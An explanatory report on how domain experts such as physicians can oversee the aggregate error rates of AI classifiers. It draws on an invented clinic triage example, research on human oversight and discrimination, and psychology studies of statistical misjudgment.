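# Training Domain Experts to Oversee the Overall Pattern of an AI System's Outputs

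## Why a pattern of AI outputs needs its own kind of oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, courts, benefits agencies, banks and social media companies all run software that classifies, scores or recommends. They usually assign this oversight to domain experts, such as physicians, judges or moderators, who are trained in the work itself and not in statistics or machine learning. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many other laws and agency policies contain similar provisions.

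Most of this oversight is case-level, meaning that a person checks, approves or overrides AI outputs one at a time. Johann Laux, who studies the law of AI oversight, described the standard picture on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, in which software examines a lung scan for cancer and a trained radiologist or oncologist checks its recommendation. In aggregate oversight, someone judges many outputs together, using rates, distributions and samples, and changes the system when they are wrong. A radiologist doing case-level oversight asks whether the software overlooked a tumor in a particular patient. For aggregate oversight, the same radiologist asks what share of tumors the software overlooked last quarter, in which patients, and whether the hospital can accept that share.

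Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a finer map, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective, on their definition, to the extent that harm becomes less likely and less severe. They then divide the work into at least three layers:

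- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many tasks and leads to changes in the system or in the work around it, such as recalibrating or retraining the model.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to order that the vendor retrain a model.

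Real-time oversight is the same as case-level oversight, and systemic oversight is mostly aggregate oversight. Compliance draws on both. The layers are roles, so one person can fill several. For example, a radiologist who overrides a bad output can also report that the same kind of error keeps happening.

### An invented example: sorting patient messages

In a hypothetical group of clinics, a model sorts 2,000 patient messages a week into urgent and routine. Nurses answer urgent messages the same day and routine ones when they can. In a typical week, 100 messages are truly urgent. The clinics' physicians have decided that the model may miss (mark as routine) at most 5% of the truly urgent messages, both overall and within each language group. An intended pattern is a written statement of this kind, which sets out how outputs should be distributed and which error rates are acceptable for whom.

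One week's results look like this:

| Patients | Urgent messages | Missed | Miss rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 80 | 4 | 5% | 95% |
| Spanish speakers | 20 | 3 | 15% | 85% |
| All | 100 | 7 | 7% | 93% |

(A real clinic would not have these counts for free. Nobody knows which "routine" messages were urgent until someone reads them, so the clinic would have to estimate the figures from a sample.)

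A physician reads the three Spanish messages that the model missed. In one, the patient asks for a refill and mentions chest tightness in the last line. Another contains a regional word for fainting. The third is four words long. A tired nurse might have missed any of them at the end of a shift, and the physician, judging them one at a time, excuses all three misses. The problem is visible in the last two columns of the table, but not in any single message.

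The *base rate* is how common a condition is among all cases. Here it is 100 in 2,000, or 5%. (The tolerated miss rate is also 5%, by coincidence.) With a base rate this low, overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure, because a model that marked every message routine would be right 95% of the time and still miss every urgent patient. The clinics therefore look at *recall*, the share of urgent messages that the system catches. But a model that marked everything urgent would have perfect recall, so recall has to be weighed against *false alarms*, the routine messages that the model marks urgent. There are 1,900 routine messages a week, so each percentage point of false alarms gives the nurses 19 extra messages to read.

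Does 3 out of 20 mean that the model fails Spanish speakers? It might not. *Sampling error* is the gap between the rate in a batch of cases and the system's underlying rate that arises only because the batch is limited. Suppose the model really does miss just 5% of urgent Spanish messages. The probability of three or more misses in a week with 20 of them is one minus the probability of zero, one or two:

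1 − (0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸) ≈ 1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189) ≈ 0.08

A model that behaved exactly as the physicians intended would still look this bad in about 8% of weeks, or roughly four weeks a year. An overseer who took a model out of use after one such week would sometimes remove one that was working as intended.

Ten weeks later the clinics have seen 200 urgent messages from Spanish speakers, and the model has missed 30 of them where the physicians' limit would lead one to expect 10. The miss rate is still 15%, the same as in the first week. What has changed is the amount of evidence. If the true rate were 5%, a count of 30 or more would turn up by chance less than once in ten million tries. (This assumes that the misses are independent of one another, which they may not quite be, since an outbreak can send in dozens of similar messages at once. But it would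 take an implausible amount of clustering to rescue the model here.)

*Drift* is a change over time in the cases, the model or the relation between them that alters how well the system works. If recall for Spanish speakers fell from 95% in spring to 85% by autumn, the cause could be a vendor's update or a new clinic whose patients describe symptoms differently. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 50 messages an 80% chance of being urgent, about 40 should turn out to be urgent. Likewise, a well-calibrated physician who is "90% sure" on ten occasions that a model is working properly should be wrong on about one of them.

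### Who should do the looking

In their main text, Gaube and colleagues assign the systemic layer to developers. Their standard example is a system designer who watches for drift over many tasks and eventually retrains the model. One of their worked cases, on hiring, divides oversight in the same way. In it, software scores recorded job interviews for "fit", and its transcription makes more errors when the audio is poor and the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, while a technician trained in technical benchmarks watches how the ratings shift between groups. The manager hears about the group figures when the technician reports a problem.

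The other three worked cases in the same paper put domain experts in the systemic layer alongside the engineers. Experienced air traffic controllers compare notes across sectors to find recurring errors. Clinicians with extra technical training routinely review the records of automated insulin pumps every quarter. For software that looks for bleeding in head scans, senior radiologists and safety teams meet weekly or monthly and have the authority to restrict or suspend the software. Part of their task is to tell random variation from systematic bias or drift, which is the same problem raised by the 3 missed messages in 20. Assigning the systemic layer to developers is therefore more of a default than a principle, which raises the question of what an expert contributes that a competent engineer with a dashboard would lack.

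Overseeing a pattern of outputs depends partly on knowing what caused it. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) uses the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. For each of three shifts in the incoming data, it gives an expert's assessment of what event probably caused the shift and whether it has changed the relation between the data and the outcome. Software can detect a shift, but it takes someone who knows the business to decide whether it matters. In the invented clinics, an engineer might notice that messages in Spanish had become much shorter since May. A nurse would know that the clinics had begun taking text messages from farmworkers that month, and that farmworkers tend to write only when something is badly wrong.

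The expert also knows how serious the errors are. Seven missed rashes and seven missed heart attacks produce the same recall. Someone also had to choose the 5% limit, which is a judgment about patients and nursing time that no dataset contains. Gaube and colleagues list ways that systemic oversight of head scans can fail, including monitoring tools that lack clinical detail and totals that hide clinically meaningful errors.

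None of this shows that experts are good at overseeing patterns of outputs. The customer example is an illustration, and it assumes an expert who deeply understands both the model and its setting. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* describes such knowledge as usually scattered and hard to reach, and proposes collecting it for the engineers on call, so engineers would still do the monitoring. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes two typical kinds of overseer: domain experts, who can judge whether outputs are accurate, and oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. Aggregate oversight needs some of both kinds of expertise. An engineer working alone may not understand what the farmworkers' texts mean, and a physician working alone may treat 3 misses in 20 as proof of a fault or dismiss them.

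### The case against relying on case-by-case checks

The clinics would probably still need this oversight even if a nurse read every message with care. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, assembled evidence against relying on that kind of review. He examined 41 documents, including statutes, official guidance and papers about risk-scoring tools in American courts and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rely on what he calls human oversight, a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction, which this report calls case-level oversight.

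He argues that people cannot reliably oversee an algorithm's outputs. They often defer to the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. They fail to act because no alert came, or they follow advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When people do overrule an algorithm, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges have frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of how the algorithm reached its result can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

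Green attributes these findings to a mismatch that more effort will not fix. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, although judging a prediction is harder than making one. He also cites a more encouraging evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which workers overrode many of the tool's errors, and he leaves open how much better design could help. His evidence dates from 2022 and earlier and comes largely from risk scores and similar decision aids, so it is a weaker guide to how a physician handles the fluent prose of a current language model. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes the careful nurse as a complete answer.

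Green's second criticism is that the policies do harm by giving people false reassurance. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because a human will check it, then blame that human when the algorithm fails. Laux similarly said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, but that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

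As a replacement he proposes institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency must first justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and must show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency plans, ideally from experiments with the people who will do the work. The public or a democratically accountable body must then review and approve the justification before the agency may use the algorithm. Once the system is running, the agency keeps collecting data on how staff use it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. (The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has argued for a comparable turn from single decisions to systems in content moderation.)

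The institutional scheme is related to aggregate oversight but different from it. Most of the scheme happens before adoption and is the responsibility of agency leaders and the public, while aggregate oversight is recurring work on a live system by people who know the field. But one of his rules applies fully to aggregate oversight: a proposed form of human oversight should be presumed not to work until someone shows that it does. People's failure at judging single outputs is no evidence that they can judge two thousand.

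### What 1,411 professionals did with a biased model

The most direct test of whether a professional at the point of decision stops a discriminatory model is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. It began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the part of applicants. Each added up rows of numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. As a stand-in for repaying a loan, each also received a small sum, saw it triple, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict who would perform well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favored men strongly and Germans less strongly.

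In the summer of 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Everyone chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how an applicant they had chosen actually performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favored.

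The warning did not measurably change how much people relied on the advice, and the professionals followed the discriminatory model as much as the fair one. They followed neither closely. When a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of the blind deference found in much of the older research. Even this weak influence changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favored women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italian applicants.

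This result calls for some caution because the participants had only a few euros at stake, and most would have earned more by fully following either model than they did with their own choices. The payments therefore rewarded following the biased model and offered nothing for fairness. A bank employee who answers to discrimination law might behave better, but would seldom get such a plain warning about the software.

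Nobody could detect a tilt against women from 12 choices of their own. The researchers found it by pooling the choices of hundreds of people, nearly 17,000 in all. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals complained that they had no feedback on whether decisions turned out well, and asked for more guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own short account of the study, calls for a move from individual oversight to an integrated system that continuously monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data about their own performance and biases. That is a sensible inference from the results, but the experiment did not test how professionals would use the pooled figures, because none of them were shown the figures.

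### What aggregate oversight cannot do for the person harmed

Aggregate oversight can cover more outputs than anyone could check one by one. But it detects harm to individuals late, because errors have to accumulate before an error rate means much.

In the invented clinics, the count of misses settles the matter only after 30 Spanish speakers with urgent problems have waited in the routine queue. If the clinics then retrain the model, that helps next month's patients but not those 30. Individual cases also matter as a point of principle. Green, despite his doubts about human checks, accepts that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision depends on ethics and context. A person who has lost a benefit or a place in the queue wants someone to look at *their* case, and an acceptable error rate doesn't give them that.

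Case-level and aggregate oversight serve different purposes, and neither replaces the other. Case-level oversight is meant to get individual decisions right. Aggregate oversight is meant to prevent future harm, as Gaube and colleagues say of work on data gathered over days or weeks. Redress is a third activity. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the seminar behind the three-layer framework, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list the examination of a contested output separately from monitoring. Monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples. A clinic that measured its miss rates perfectly would still need a nurse who can overrule the model in individual cases and a way for patients to complain.

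Aggregate oversight can also help injured people whom a complaints process misses. A right to have a human reconsider an automated decision puts the burden on people already harmed, as Green points out, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to use it. A patient whose message sat for three days may never learn that a model had sorted it. Once the clinics know that the model works poorly for Spanish speakers, they can review ten weeks of Spanish messages marked routine, find the urgent ones and phone the patients, though for some the call will come too late.

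The delay is also longer for smaller groups. Spanish speakers send 20 urgent messages a week, so 200 accumulate in ten weeks. A language group that sends two a week would need almost two years to provide the same amount of evidence. During that time, a fault in how the group is treated can be mistaken for chance, so members of smaller groups depend more on someone reading their messages one at a time.

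## What experts misjudge when they look at many cases

Psychologists have long studied how people mistake a fault for chance, or chance for a fault. Since the early 1970s, researchers have tested how well people judge samples, rates and changes without calculating. Most of the experiments used students and colored balls, and none described here involved overseeing an AI system. They are still relevant to aggregate oversight because someone watching a model's miss rate faces the same statistical problems, and because trained professionals made several of the same errors.

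### Small samples

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a question put to 95 undergraduates. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Which hospital records more such days? Of the students, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 chose the smaller. The correct answer is the smaller hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will record about 55 such days a year (15% of days), while the larger will record about 25 (7%).

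Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a sample by how closely it resembles the population it came from, which doesn't depend on the sample's size. The same habit distorts how people weigh evidence. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one color and one-third of the other. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the first person has better evidence that the urn is mostly red, since 80% is more striking than 60%. But each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so what matters is how many more red balls than white were drawn. The small sample has 3 more, which gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1. The large one has 4 more, which gives 16 to 1.

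The physicians in the invented clinics have a similar problem. Suppose they are judging whether the model misses 5% or 15% of urgent messages from Spanish speakers. Each missed message multiplies the odds of the 15% rate by 3 (0.15/0.05), and each caught message multiplies them by about 0.895 (0.85/0.95). One week with 3 misses in 20 urgent messages therefore favors the 15% rate by 3³ × 0.895¹⁷, or about 4 to 1. Ten such weeks, with 30 misses in 200, favor it by more than a million to one.

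People can err in the other direction too. In two experiments that rewarded accuracy, reported in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) found that participants overestimated how often short runs of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how reliably large samples would be close to the true proportion. A physician with both biases would make too much of 3 misses in 20 and too little of 30 in 200.

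Statistical training only partly protects experts from these misjudgments. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971) reports a questionnaire given to psychologists at two professional meetings. In one question, respondents read about an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. They then estimated how likely it was that a separate test of another 10 people would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable figure is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer close to that.

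Another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions is closer to the overseer's job. A student finds a surprising effect in 40 animals, repeats the work on 20 more, and gets a weaker result in the same direction that is no longer significant. Chance could easily produce a gap that size. Yet the most common advice, from 30 of 77 respondents, was to look for an explanation, which they called "an exercise in explaining noise". They add that a researcher who finds a cause for every deviation never sees chance at work, so the mistaken belief survives. An experienced physician can think of causes more readily than most people, such as a new clinic, a holiday weekend or a nurse on leave.

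In 2023, when the peer-review service Peer Community In recommended a plan to replicate the famous 1971 article, it called the original "shockingly sparse" on method. *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022) reports a better-documented test. The researchers gave 100 people who had studied life or social sciences at university a quiz with six questions about sample size. On average, participants answered fewer than two of the six correctly, compared with the one and a half expected from guessing.

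Participants then played 80 rounds of a game, watching two groups of data points grow from 10 to as many as 320 each and betting on whether the groups really differed. They got better at the game but not at the quiz. On some quiz questions they did ask for more data, but they asked as readily with 160 observations, when the evidence was already overwhelming, as with 10. In the clinics, waiting another month would make sense after the first week but not after the tenth.

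Small samples also lead people to misjudge the effects of their own interventions. An unusually good or bad result is partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who overlooked this. Their trainees usually flew worse after praise for a smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one, so the instructors concluded that criticism works and praise backfires. The physicians could make the same mistake. If the model's true miss rate for Spanish speakers were 5%, a week with three misses would be followed, on average, by a week with one. If the physicians had asked the vendor for an adjustment in between, they would probably have credited it for the improvement.

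### Base rates

Tversky and Kahneman also showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high for the first set of participants, but both sets gave nearly the same answers. One sketch, of a 30-year-old named Dick, contained no clue to his profession, and participants still put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, so they understood base rates but ignored them when given a description of a person.

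Physicians have overestimated how likely a positive test result is to mean disease. Suppose 1% of 40-year-old women in routine screening have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive result then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. In a 1982 study by David Eddy, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%.

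In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argue that errors on this problem come largely from its format. They restate it in *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases in the proportions in which they occur. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so people don't have to consider it separately.

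To test this, they gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 such problems in different formats. An answer counted only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. 16% of answers passed when the problems used probabilities, compared with 46% when they used natural frequencies. A shorter version of the problems, which supplied some of the intermediate results, raised these figures to 28% and 50%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians also did better with frequencies on each of four diagnostic tasks, reaching the right answer 46% of the time. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs supports the general finding. Natural frequencies only partly fix the problem, however, since more than half of the answers were still wrong.

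Overseers face this problem whenever users complain about false alarms. Suppose the model in the invented example also marks 10% of routine messages urgent. In a typical week, it sends the nurses 93 urgent messages and 190 routine ones. About two out of three alerts are false, so a nurse who reads them all day could easily conclude that the model hardly works, although its recall is 93%.

Experts can also mistake a change in the base rate for a change in the model. If a bad winter doubled the number of urgent messages to 200 in 2,000, a model with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms would send 186 true alerts and 180 false ones. The nurses would find the alerts much more trustworthy, even though the model sorted each kind of message as accurately as before.

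The counts have to come from cases as they arrive. An auditor might pull 100 urgent and 100 routine messages from the files and report that the model flagged 93 of the urgent ones and 10 of the routine ones. These are not natural frequencies, because the auditor fixed the share of urgent messages at 50%. Anyone reasoning from them would conclude that 93 of every 103 alerts were right.

### Noise and real change

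An expert deciding whether the latest figures signal drift has to consider time as well as sample size. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied a simple version of this problem with two bins of balls. A computer draws from a mostly red bin, and before any draw it may switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants state the probability that the switch has happened. The right answer depends on the colors drawn, how different the bins are, and how likely a switch is. Each ball is a precise signal if the bins are very different and a noisy one if they are similar. The system is unstable if switches are likely.

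Suppose the first two balls are blue. In a noisy, stable system, the bins are 60% and 40% red, so a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before it, and there is a 5% chance of a switch before each draw. The odds that the switch has happened are

(0.05 × 1.5² + 0.0475 × 1.5) / 0.9025 ≈ 0.2,

which is a probability of 17%. The first term covers a switch before the first ball, the second a switch between the two balls, and the denominator no switch at all. Now make the system precise and unstable, with bins that are 90% and 10% red and a 20% chance of switching. The odds become

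(0.20 × 9² + 0.16 × 9) / 0.64 ≈ 28,

or 97%. Someone who answered 60% both times would be overreacting in the first system and underreacting in the second. (The example comes from Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*. They print 92% for the second system, which is the answer for a 10% chance of switching.)

Massey and Wu use the term *system neglect* for this tendency to respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. They tested 40 University of Chicago students in 12 systems, with the bin contents and switching probability on screen throughout. With the noisiest bins, a blue ball should have multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5, but in the model Massey and Wu fitted to the students' answers, the factor was about 2. With the most precise bins, it should have been 9 but was about 5.5. System neglect predicts only how people's reactions in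 one system compare with their reactions in another. By the simplest measure, the change in people's estimates after a blue ball, the students underreacted in 11 of the 12 systems, and most of all in the one that was most precise and least stable.

At the clinics, this makes two different mistakes likely. With only 20 urgent Spanish messages a week, the miss rate is noisy, and if the vendor seldom changes the model, an overseer will be relatively prone to see changes that haven't happened. The false alarm rate is much more precise, because there are 1,900 routine messages a week and nurses open every one that the model marks urgent. Suppose the vendor starts updating the model every month, and after one update false alarms rise from 10% to 13%. An overseer might overlook this change because three points seems small beside a miss rate of 15% where the physicians wanted 5%. But if messages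 are independent of one another, an unchanged model would produce a week that bad about once in 100,000 weeks, far less often than a week with three missed Spanish messages.

Practice reduced system neglect a little but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues gave 240 students 20 rounds each in a single system, with feedback after every round on when the switch had occurred. In the last four rounds, 40 of 48 comparisons between systems still went in the predicted direction. Students learned most where signals were precise, and Li and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the consistency of the feedback. In some systems, the best response in one round also did well in other rounds, so students could learn from it, while in other systems it often did badly in later rounds.

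### Vivid, recent and expected errors

People often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman named the *availability* heuristic. In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged which sex had more names on it. They chose whichever sex had the more famous names, and they were wrong each time. Recent events also come to mind more easily, so seeing an overturned car by the road temporarily raises a driver's estimate of how common accidents are.

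The physician who read the missed message about chest tightness will remember it, but not the 93 urgent messages that the model caught. That one message may count for more than the rate if the next meeting is about whether to keep the model. Graphing the rate over time doesn't remove the problem by itself. Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, describe a bias in which readers of such charts focus on the most extreme and most recent points, even when these lie within ordinary variation. Control charts, which mark how far chance alone would normally move a rate, can limit this bias.

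Experts can also see a pattern because they expect one. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which Chapman and Chapman showed people the diagnoses of hypothetical mental patients, along with a drawing of a person by each patient. People greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when the two were negatively related in the material, and they missed relationships that were there. The participants were laypeople, but the connection they reported was one that clinicians already believed in. A nurse who expects the model to misread slang will notice each time it does, and may overlook that it does worse with very short messages.

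### From a few good answers to the rest

Overseers have usually tried the system themselves before they see any rates. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from such trials. They collected 19,000 examples in which people saw a language model get a question right or wrong and then judged where else it would succeed, across 79 tasks from two standard collections of tests. These judgments were regular enough for software to predict, but the models' successes did not follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

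GPT-4 is several generations old, so the comparison between models is out of date. The human habit is probably more durable, though the study is about deciding where to use a model, which is a different task from overseeing one. If a colleague can pick out an unusual heart complaint from a long, rambling message, it is reasonable to trust them with a short, plain one, but the same inference may fail for software. One of the three Spanish messages the model missed was four words long, and a physician who had tested the model on difficult cases might never have thought to try it.

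### Why experience with cases doesn't carry over

In 2009 Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through prompt, clear feedback. A nurse who sorts messages by hand can come close to meeting both conditions. Chest tightness, for example, is a real cue, and she often learns within hours whether the patient was in trouble.

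Hardly any of this holds for the model's error rate. The nurse might handle thousands of messages a year, but a weekly miss rate gives her only 52 figures, each affected by chance. She may never find out that a message was wrongly sorted, and the model may change before she has learned how it behaves.

A further reason, according to Tversky and Kahneman, is that people don't group their experiences in ways that would reveal the pattern. All readers have seen evidence that average word length varies more from line to line of a book than from page to page, but almost none have noticed, because they don't keep track of word length. Similarly, people rarely discover that they are badly calibrated, because they don't count how often their confident judgments turn out right. In the studies Tversky and Kahneman review, people gave ranges that they were 98% certain contained some unknown quantity,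 but the true value fell outside about 30% of the time.

A physician's skill with individual patients is therefore weak evidence of skill at judging patterns across many cases. A physician who regularly saw measured rates might learn to read them, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest that this would depend on whether the feedback was consistent.

### What people judge well

Psychologists have long disagreed about how deep these failures go. Richard Nisbett and others concluded from other experiments that people do take sample size into account in a wide range of tasks. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point to research showing that people are sensitive to how often things occur, including single letters and pairs of letters. A nurse's impression that "about a third" of alerts are real may be quite accurate if she has seen all of them and none stands out. But she can't estimate recall from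 the alerts, because it depends on messages she never opened.

People did fairly well even in the experiments on change. Li and colleagues paid students according to the accuracy of their estimates. Someone who calculated perfectly would have earned $12.95 on average, and someone who always answered 50% would have earned $8.00. The students earned $11.05, about three-fifths of the way from the lower figure to the higher. People also do better when they can see what chance looks like. Bishop and colleagues describe an experiment in which Morey and Hoekstra asked scientists to judge whether two simulated groups differed and let them compare the data with random reshufflings of it. Of the 136 scientists whose groups did not really differ, 86% correctly said so.

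There is less evidence for the claim that experts notice meaningful oddities that a metric misses. Gaube and colleagues expect domain experts to judge outputs with "domain knowledge and context-specific insights", but they describe this role without testing it. The claim is still plausible, since a miss rate would not show that one of the three Spanish messages contained a regional word for fainting. A nurse who recognized the word could ask for every message containing it and count how many the model had marked routine, so that her observation no longer depended on how well she remembered the case.

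Natural frequencies have the most direct experimental support of the aids in the table below. Most of the others are inferred from the kind of error they address, and the experiments described here did not test them on people who oversee AI.

| Limit | What it does to an overseer | Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in small samples | Treats 3 misses in 20 as proof of a fault | Show the count beside the rate, and calculate how often chance would produce it |
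| Distrust of large samples | Still wants more data after 30 misses in 200 | Decide beforehand how much evidence is enough |
| Regression toward the mean | Credits a fix for a recovery that was coming anyway | Compare several weeks before and after the fix |
| Base-rate neglect | Takes a flood of false alarms as a sign of poor recall | Give natural frequencies, counted from cases as they arrive |
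| System neglect | Overreacts to noisy counts from a stable model, and underreacts to precise ones from a model that changes often | Use a control chart for each rate, with the dates of model updates marked |
| Vivid, recent or expected errors | Lets one memorable message outweigh the rate | Tally errors in a random sample |
| Generalizing from a few answers | Assumes that a model good at hard messages can handle easy ones | Test the model on each kind of message it will receive |

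## Writing down the intended pattern before looking at results

Most of these aids assume that the overseers already know what they expect of the model. Gaube and colleagues make the same assumption when they define monitoring as observing a system against benchmarks such as pre-defined thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. But an expert may start with only a vague expectation that the system should behave as they would want. No result can contradict that expectation, because an expert who sees the results first can always decide that they were roughly what they wanted. Writing down the intended pattern beforehand replaces the vague expectation with statements that data could prove wrong.

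### Rules that data can contradict

The physicians in the invented clinics first have to define "urgent". Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* that the word's meaning varies with a clinician's specialty, experience and location, and say they know of no accepted standard outside emergency medicine. With a team of clinicians, they wrote a six-level scale for patient messages, from life-threatening symptoms down to symptoms that need no attention. The clinics could use its top two levels and call a message urgent if the patient needs emergency or same-day care.

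The physicians can then write the rest. (These limits are invented too. A longer document might branch by type of case, like the decision tree that the US disability agency uses.)

| Kind of statement | The clinics' rule | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate | The model marks 10–20% of messages urgent | A week with fewer than 200 or more than 400 |
| Misses | At most 5% of urgent messages over ten weeks, overall and in each language group | 30 misses in 200 urgent Spanish messages |
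| False alarms | At most 15% of routine messages | Well over 285 a week |
| Never | No message that reports current chest pain or tightness, fainting, trouble breathing or suicidal thoughts goes to the routine queue | One such message |
| Cost ratio | One missed urgent message is as bad as 50 false alarms | A setting that adds more than 50 false alarms for each extra urgent message it catches |

Each language group is a *slice*, a subgroup of cases that the overseers examine separately.

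The output rate is the least informative measure but the easiest to check, because the clinics can count urgent marks without knowing which were right. The model usually marks 283 messages a week urgent, or 14% of the total.

Every percentage also needs a stated denominator. The 190 false alarms are 10% of the routine messages but 67% of the alerts. A physician who wrote only "at most 15% false alarms" could later pick whichever figure supported the conclusion they preferred.

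The "never" rule covers errors that the physicians would not accept however rare they were, and checking it doesn't take ten weeks of data. Two of the three Spanish messages missed in the first week, the ones about chest tightness and fainting, would each have broken it.

The cost ratio determines whether reducing one kind of error justifies more of the other. Suppose the vendor offers a more sensitive setting that would catch 2 more urgent messages a week but raise the false alarm rate from 10% to 13%, adding 57 false alarms. That is 28.5 false alarms for each extra catch, which is a good trade at a ratio of 50 and a bad one at 20. The ratio also determines the probability threshold a well-calibrated model should use for marking messages urgent. At a ratio of 50, if a message has probability *p* of being urgent, marking it routine has an expected cost of 50*p*, and marking it urgent has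 an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Marking it urgent is better when 50*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51, about 2%.

Trauma surgeons have had written tolerances like these for years. According to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, the American College of Surgeons has suggested that trauma systems can accept underrating 5% of patients and overrating 25–35%. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* reports that a Swiss trauma center compared three years of its own alarms with these limits and found that it underrated 20% and overrated 76%. The center then estimated the effects of changing its criteria. If it stopped raising alarms for car and truck passengers based on the type of accident alone, it would avoid 257 needless alarms and miss 8 additional severe injuries, or about 32 alarms avoided per miss. If it required a deeper loss of consciousness, it would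 avoid 28 needless alarms and miss 9 additional severe injuries, or about 3 per miss. A team that considered one missed injury as bad as 10 needless alarms would drop the passenger rule and keep the current consciousness threshold.

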